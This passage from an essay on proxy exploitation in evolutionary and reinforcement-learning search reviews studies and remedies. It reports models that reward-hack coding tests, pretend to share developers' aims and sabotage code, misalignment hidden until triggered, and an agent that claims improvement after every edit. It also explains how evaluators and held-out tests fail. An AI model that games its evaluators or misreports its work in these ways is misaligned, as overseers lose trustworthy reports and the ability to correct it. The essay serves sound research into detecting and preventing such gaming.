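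Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each output token cost 1 unit. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. A language model wrote each replacement's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. A neutral condition removed two random agents each round and also chose which prompts to vary at random. The figures are averages over ten runs.

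| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money, an agent that writes 309 of them loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, so selection favours agents that write less. The survivors had prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and without written working the model usually got the arithmetic wrong. Accuracy therefore collapsed, although agents in that market were neither paid nor charged for it. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across the 1,751 agents, so this is what animal breeders call a correlated response.

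The neutral condition is valuable because rewriting prompts may itself have raised accuracy, an effect that belongs in the second term of the Price equation. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%, which wasn't statistically significant but suggests that selection may have caused only part of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% went in the opposite direction, so it is much clearer evidence of selection.

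Nobody told the agents or the model that rewrote the prompts about the payments, and the agents got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have been scheming. Pilgrim and colleagues say the outcome resembles selfish behaviour although no agent was pursuing its own interest. They also acknowledge that they used only one model, chose a task in which they knew the two traits were linked, and adjusted some settings in a pilot.

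The study is direct evidence about evolution, because it has variation, inheritance and selection. It is much weaker evidence about goals. The model's weights never changed, and an agent that stays silent because its prompt requires silence hasn't come to value saving money. The same model might show its work again under a different prompt.

### From exploiting rewards to wider misbehaviour

Training that alters the model itself provides evidence of a deeper change. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations, such as by pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating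 with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

When the training instructions in the study described the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned to use them, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The reward favoured the same exploits in both cases, but what the model learned from them depended on how the instructions framed the behaviour. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts was only partly effective, since the model then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common interventions can hide such misalignment so that it appears only when certain triggers are in the context.

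Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on shortcuts can learn a general strategy of treating the evaluator as something separate from the task. If that explanation is right, the effect requires a good deal of prior knowledge about tests and the people who set them, which a language model gets from human text. A network with a few dozen neurons that evolved in an arena has no such knowledge, so an exploit there would probably not develop into a general strategy.

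Evolved coding agents fall between these cases. The Darwin Gödel Machine left its language model unchanged, so an exploit that spread through the archive couldn't alter the model's dispositions the way Anthropic's training did. That protection would end if someone trained the next model on the logs of the highest-scoring agents.

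## Ways to keep a fitness score tied to its target

When a candidate exploits the score, most experimenters change the score and run the search again. This often works. All three GenProg projects, for example, ended with working programs. An experimenter can also keep the exploiting candidate as a test case that every later version of the score has to rank low, so that later changes don't undo the fix.

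It is hard to know when to stop repairing a fitness score. Suppose a researcher trying to evolve a network with memory repairs the score until the winner looks right. Her arena allows ten exploits, and she would recognise seven of them by watching the creature. After at most seven repairs, the search ends with either a network that has memory or one that uses one of the other three exploits, and she can't tell which kind she has. Wahi distinguishes cases like this, where the evaluator and candidates both change, from adaptation to a fixed evaluator, and warns against assuming that a defence against one also controls the other. Keeping a collection of old exploits stops them from coming back, but it doesn't cover new ones that score well because of the latest repair.

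Repair therefore depends on how well people can inspect the winners. They can easily spot a falling tower, but a network that eats every other item is harder to notice. AlphaEvolve's users found exploits that its critique agent had missed. To estimate how many exploits inspection misses, an experimenter could hide known ones among the winners and count how many a colleague catches. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because the test can include only exploits that somebody has already thought of.

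### Randomised tests

Some exploits rely on a regularity in the test conditions. Varying the conditions at random removes the regularity, as shuffling the food and poison did. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi made this a general method for evolving robot controllers in crude simulators. He randomly varied the features he didn't want the controllers to rely on. One controller, which had to remember which side a light was on and turn that way at a junction, worked on a real robot.

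Random tests also add luck to the scores, which lowers their heritability. If each network gets its own random arena, one may win because its arena was easy. The experimenter can avoid this by drawing new arenas for every generation but giving all candidates in a generation the same ones. If she carries the best candidate over unchanged, she has to retest it on the new arenas, or it could keep a high score from an easy set indefinitely.

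The method protects only against regularities that the experimenter varies, so it may not expose an error in the simulator, such as Feldt's overflow. It can also favour a random strategy, as it did with Ofria's organisms.

### Held-out evaluation

A held-out evaluation tests the target property with material that selection never uses. It can reveal that candidates have exploited the score, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. In their searches on the Polyglot benchmark, Darzi and colleagues used 16 programming tasks to fit the formula that predicts scores, another 64 to choose parents and the final agent, and the remaining 145 only to score that agent.

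Researchers can lose this protection even if they never use the held-out tasks during evolution. Suppose an experimenter evolves networks with one fitness function, measures the winner's memory on held-out arenas, dislikes the result and revises the function. After 20 versions, she publishes the one with the best held-out result. She has now used the held-out test to select among fitness functions. If the 20 versions are equally good and each held-out result has a random error of 3 percentage points, the best will look about 5.6 points better than it is.

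Exploits can pass the held-out test in the same way. If each version has a 5% chance of producing a winner whose exploit also works in the held-out arenas, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will, and that winner may well have the best result. The experimenter can keep another set of arenas for a single test at the end. If she revises the score again after seeing that result, she needs new arenas.

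*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a search that selects on hidden tests from the start. AIDE² rewrites the code of an agent that solves machine-learning and programming tasks. The agent sees a public score while working on a task, but AIDE² grades it by the average score of its solutions on private data, and keeps a rewrite only if that grade is higher than the best so far. This is close to an evolutionary algorithm with one parent at a time, in which a language model writes the mutations.

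Hiding the private data prevents the agent from directly optimising its grade while it works, but the outer search still selects on that grade. In an eight-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Because the search used the grade to select rewrites, Srikanth and colleagues don't treat the rise as evidence of improvement on other tasks. They tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. The final agent matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years. However, an agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so a higher hidden grade didn't mean better results on every benchmark.

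The researchers also checked for exploits on a kind of task absent from the search, speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each program ran on its own. The researchers then put the programs into the training code of three neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted exploits in 21 of 38 cases (55%) for the first agent, 15 (39%) for the agent from step 47 and 12 (32%) for the last one. The engineers' agent also had 15, so the final agent had only three fewer.

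This result is encouraging because nobody had selected for fewer exploits, but it comes from one line of descent, and the researchers can't tell which rewrites caused it. The final agent had a rule that penalised solutions whose scores were far from the median of the best ones. When the researchers replayed this rule on the outside benchmarks, it never changed which solution the agent chose, though someone inspecting the code could easily have credited it with the improvement. Another rewrite fixed a scoring script that crashed on every test when one test failed. The repair was useful, but it also suggests that the agent's code was not completely separate from its evaluator.

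A held-out test can also be too similar to the tests used for selection. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on either a benchmark's training set or its test set. Performance was nearly the same, so a high test score could not show that the models had learned anything that works more widely. The same methods did poorly when the researchers changed the distribution or difficulty of the questions. Similarly, the experimenter with the arena would get a stronger test by moving the food away from the walls than by using new random arenas from the same generator.

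### Tests that evolve with the candidates

An experimenter can evolve the tests instead of choosing them, using a second population in which each test gains points when candidates fail it. The classic demonstration is Danny Hillis's work on sorting networks, published in 1990. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted a network that sorts any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible.

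Mathematicians had proved that a network that correctly sorts every string of zeros and ones can sort any input. Testing every candidate on all 65,536 such strings for 16 inputs would have taken too long, and a small random sample is a weak test because a partly evolved network already sorts most strings. Hillis therefore evolved small sets of test strings alongside the networks. Each network was scored on how well it sorted the strings it was tested on, and each test set was scored on how well its strings exposed networks' failures. When many networks shared a weakness, test sets that exposed it became more common.

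Hillis's best network used 65 comparisons with ordinary tests and 61 with evolving tests, one more than the best design known at the time. He had given the first population the 32 comparisons that the best known designs start with, so evolution had to find only the rest.

Contests of this kind can stall if the tests become so hard that every candidate fails, or so easy that every candidate passes, because selection then has no differences in score to act on. As a remedy, John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock proposed giving the highest score to tests that beat many candidates, but not as many as possible.

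When networks and their tests evolve together, the two populations can cycle. Networks might adapt to arenas with food in the corners, lose that skill while adapting to arenas with food in the centre, and then face food in the corners again. Each population keeps beating the other's latest members, but neither improves. Experimenters can reduce the problem by keeping an archive of old tests and including some in every evaluation.

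Evolving the tests helps them find more of the cases in which a candidate fails, but it doesn't improve the definition of failure. Hillis could use tests that no person had checked, because a program can tell whether a list is in order. If arenas evolved to make networks eat less, the hardest ones would contain no food, and even the useful ones would still measure memory by how much the networks ate.

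*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) extends the idea to evaluators that evolve alongside language-model agents. The objective can change only between stages called epochs, so scores from the same epoch remain comparable. On two coding benchmarks, where tests can establish the right answer, the resulting agents beat a baseline called HGM-H. The paper also reports improvement at writing research papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. An evolving judge is most needed for such tasks, but they also make it hardest to notice if a writer and its judge start making the same mistake. To detect this, someone has to compare their work with a standard that didn't evolve with them.

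### Combining several measures

Another approach is to use several proxies and hope that a candidate can't exploit them all. Suppose four proxies each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 with the target property. Each is then 0.7 times the property plus an error with a variance of 0.51. If the four errors are independent, averaging the proxies cuts the error variance to 0.51/4, or about 0.13, and the average correlates with the property at

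0.7 / √(0.49 + 0.1275) ≈ 0.89.

If all four proxies share the same error, averaging removes none of it and the correlation with the target stays at 0.7. If their errors correlate 0.5 with each other, averaging the four raises the correlation with the target to 0.78, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.81. A fifth measure built on the same idea of memory may therefore add less than one whose errors have different causes.

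When the proxies' errors are independent, selecting the top 10% on the average of four proxies raises the target property by 1.56 standard deviations, compared with 1.23 for a single proxy. Averaging also helps against the 100 exploits in the earlier population of 100,000. An exploit that scores 6 on one proxy but has a target property of −2 would score about −1.4 on each of the other three, so its average is 0.45, well below the cutoff of about 1.0 for the top 10%.

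A large enough score on one proxy can still defeat the average. If an exploit scored 20 on one proxy instead of 6, its average would be about 3.95, higher than any ordinary candidate is likely to reach. Its median would still be −1.4. Neither statistic helps if the exploit inflates all four proxy scores.

Averaging separate measures can also hide signs that one of them is being exploited. Wahi describes a commercial case in which a change to a language model's prompt raised the pass rate for the quality of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at identifying defects, measured separately, didn't change. Averaging the two would have shown a gain of about 28 points and hidden the fact that only one had improved.

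Several selection rules combine measures without adding them. One is to multiply them, as in Floreano and Mondada's score for the maze robot. Pareto selection removes a candidate only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced for evolving programs, picks each parent as follows:

1. Put the measures, usually individual test cases, in a random order.
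2. Keep only the candidates with the best result on the first measure.
3. Among those, keep only the best on the next measure, and continue until one candidate is left or the measures run out. If several are left, choose one at random.

The table applies these rules to three networks from the arena: E (ten items, no returns), D (four items, three returns) and F (six items, one return). Its last column uses the exploits that score 6 on one of four proxies.

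| Rule | Parents chosen from D, E and F | Treatment of an exploit of one proxy in four |
|---|---|---|
| Product of food and returns | D, with 12 against 6 for F and 0 for E | Low values on the other measures pull its score down |
| Pareto selection | All three survive | It survives, because no ordinary candidate beats it on the proxy it fools |
| Lexicase selection | D or E, each half the time | Exploits supply a quarter of the parents if all fool the same proxy |

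Multiplying the measures gives the strongest protection here, but it only works if the measures are never negative. It also brings back the bootstrap problem, because every product is zero if no network in the first generation returns to a food site.

Pareto selection and lexicase selection protect specialists, which may have half of a solution that later candidates can complete. They protect E, the wall-follower, for the same reason. Lexicase selection also never picks F, but a common variant for continuous measures, which keeps every candidate within a margin of the best, would. With a margin of four items, E and F both remain when food is considered first, and F then wins on returns.

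Pareto selection discriminates less as the number of measures grows. Suppose 100 candidates have independent random scores on each measure. With two measures, Pareto selection keeps about 5 candidates that no other candidate beats on every measure. With four measures it keeps 28, and with ten it keeps 94, so it hardly selects. Lexicase selection still discriminates with hundreds of test cases, and in experiments on evolving programs it solved more benchmark problems than tournament selection did. But a program that passes every test without doing the task, like the GenProg program that returned an empty list, survives lexicase selection whatever the order of the tests.

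### Discounting scores that the evaluators dispute

Disagreement between measures can also indicate that a score is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Its method trains several networks to predict the long-term value of each action and collects several ratings of each action's reward. The more the networks or the raters disagree, the less weight the agent gives to the reward.

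Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with the comparison methods. That figure comes from simple grid worlds, though the tests also included simulated walking robots. The raters were three simulated annotators. The method assumes that disagreement is high wherever the reward is badly wrong.

That assumption holds for the exploit with scores of 6, −1.4, −1.4 and −1.4, whose standard deviation is 3.7, but fails for an exploit that scores 6 on all four proxies, because the proxies agree. An evolutionary algorithm that subtracted a penalty for disagreement would therefore favour exploits that work on every proxy. It could also remove good candidates that are unfamiliar, which would lose some of what novelty search and MAP-Elites are meant to preserve. Singha tested the method only on reinforcement learning, where both problems may take a different form.

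### Testing the evaluator

A stress test changes something that should not affect the score and checks whether the score changes anyway. For a creature that appears to jump, the experimenter could rerun the simulation with smaller time steps. A real jump would reach about the same height, but one produced by a collision error might disappear. The experimenter can run this test without a way to measure the target property, as long as they know something that is irrelevant to it.

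In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) describe a general detector for proxy gaming. They change features such as an answer's formatting, check that its meaning has stayed the same, and measure how much of the score depended on those features. They compared the detector's verdicts with human annotations.

| | Reinforcement learning | Language-model training |
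|---|---|---|
| Annotated cases | 2,156 | 1,200 |
| Flagged cases that were exploits | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| Exploits that the test flagged | 81.7% | 78.6% |

When Shihab and colleagues used the detector to correct training, exploits fell by 54.6% in reinforcement learning, and the share of comparisons in which people preferred the language model's answers rose by 8.3 percentage points. The changes that expose an exploit differ between domains, so a researcher who evolves networks would have to design new changes.

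The detector wasn't tested on evolution, where its value would depend on whether candidates can inherit the ability to escape it. Suppose 0.1% of a population exploits the score, tournaments of two double that share each generation, and the detector removes 81.7% of exploits before each tournament. If exploits escape by chance, their share shrinks by almost two-thirds per generation. If 18.3% escape because of how they work, and their offspring work the same way, the detector removes the rest once and then has no further effect, which delays the exploits' takeover of the population by about two and a half generations. Ofria's mutation filter failed because the ability to escape it could be inherited.

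### Checks outside the candidate's reach

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much an evaluator's information matters. A language-model agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A visitor simulator, on a separate network the agent could not reach, calculated how many visitors would sign up. After each edit, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep the change. Each evaluator had three runs of six edits, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

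| Evaluator | Kept edits that brought no improvement | Highest sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the simulator kept only edits that raised its count. The agent reported an improvement after every edit, so its reports couldn't distinguish useful edits from harmful ones. The stronger model could judge whether an edit followed good marketing practice but couldn't determine how the simulated visitors would respond. It kept 40% of the harmful edits and rejected 37.5% of the useful ones.

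Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task with requirements it could check in the files, such as having exactly three sign-up steps. This time it kept no useless edits. So the judge was capable enough but had lacked the relevant evidence in the earlier task. A person who inspects an evolved network's wiring may also lack relevant evidence if the network's success depends on how the simulator behaves.

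The simulator was still a proxy. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, the simulator counted the rise in sign-ups as an improvement, although the extra users might have been fake, which is why the judge had rejected that kind of change. The simulator also used the same random visitors each time, so chance never changed whether an edit appeared to help or hurt. Results from real visitors would be noisier, and an external check would then keep some bad edits too. Park and Choi call their work a preliminary pilot with one agent model. Their loop keeps or rejects one edit at a time, so it resembles a search with a single parent, and they didn't test selection among a population of candidates.

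### Selecting less strongly

The remedies so far are meant to improve the information used to select candidates. An experimenter can also accept that the score is imperfect and optimise it less. In the earlier example with repeated tournaments, stopping at generation 6 would have kept the target property near its peak.

She needs a held-out measure of the property to know when to stop. She can save every generation, measure a sample from each, and go back to the generation that scores best. At generation 6 only 6% of candidates were exploits, so a sample of 20 would contain no exploits about 29% of the time, but the decline in later generations would be obvious.

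Early stopping also assumes that a decline will continue. Wahi cites theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing the best of several language-model outputs, in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. In the last case, stopping at the first decline would be a mistake. Evolution on a deceptive landscape can also fall before it rises.

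Quantilisation limits selection in a different way. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 for artificial agents that choose actions. Instead of taking the highest-scoring option, the agent chooses at random from the top fraction q of some trusted starting distribution. This gives a bound that requires no knowledge of how the score can fail:

expected harm after selection ≤ (1/q) × expected harm before selection.

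Choosing at random from the top 10% multiplies the probability of any option by at most 10, so it also multiplies average harm by at most 10, provided harm is never negative. In the population with 100 exploits, exploits make up 0.1% of candidates, so they can make up at most 1% of the top 10%, and they did reach that share. Choosing the single highest scorer would select an exploit every time.

When the score is sound, choosing at random from the top 10% gives worse results than choosing the highest scorer. Without exploits, the best of 100,000 candidates would score about 4.4 and have an expected property value of about 3.1, while a random choice from the top 10% has an average property value of 1.23. Making q smaller recovers some of the difference but weakens the bound in proportion. At q = 0.1%, the bound allows every selected candidate to be an exploit, as happened in that example.

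An evolutionary algorithm that keeps a random sample of the top 10% already quantilises once per generation, but the bound on harm multiplies with each round. Without mutation, harm can rise by a factor of up to 100 after two rounds and 1,000 after three. With tournaments of two, the limit is a factor of 2 per generation, so after eight generations the bound on exploits is 25.6%, close to the 23% in the earlier table.

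Other measures of how far selection has moved a population can look more reassuring than this. For choosing the best of n outputs, Wahi reports a bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Ten generations of two-candidate tournaments without mutation correspond to n = 1,024, which gives a bound of about 5.9, and doubling n again adds only about 0.7. But a change of this size is enough to concentrate selection on exploits, which would make up 64% of the population after those ten generations. Wahi warns that distance alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a method is.

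The guarantee doesn't hold over a whole run, because mutation can create new exploits. The experimenter could restore the bound by drawing all her candidates from a distribution she trusts and selecting only once. For her, that would mean random networks, and even the top 1% of those would probably have very little memory.
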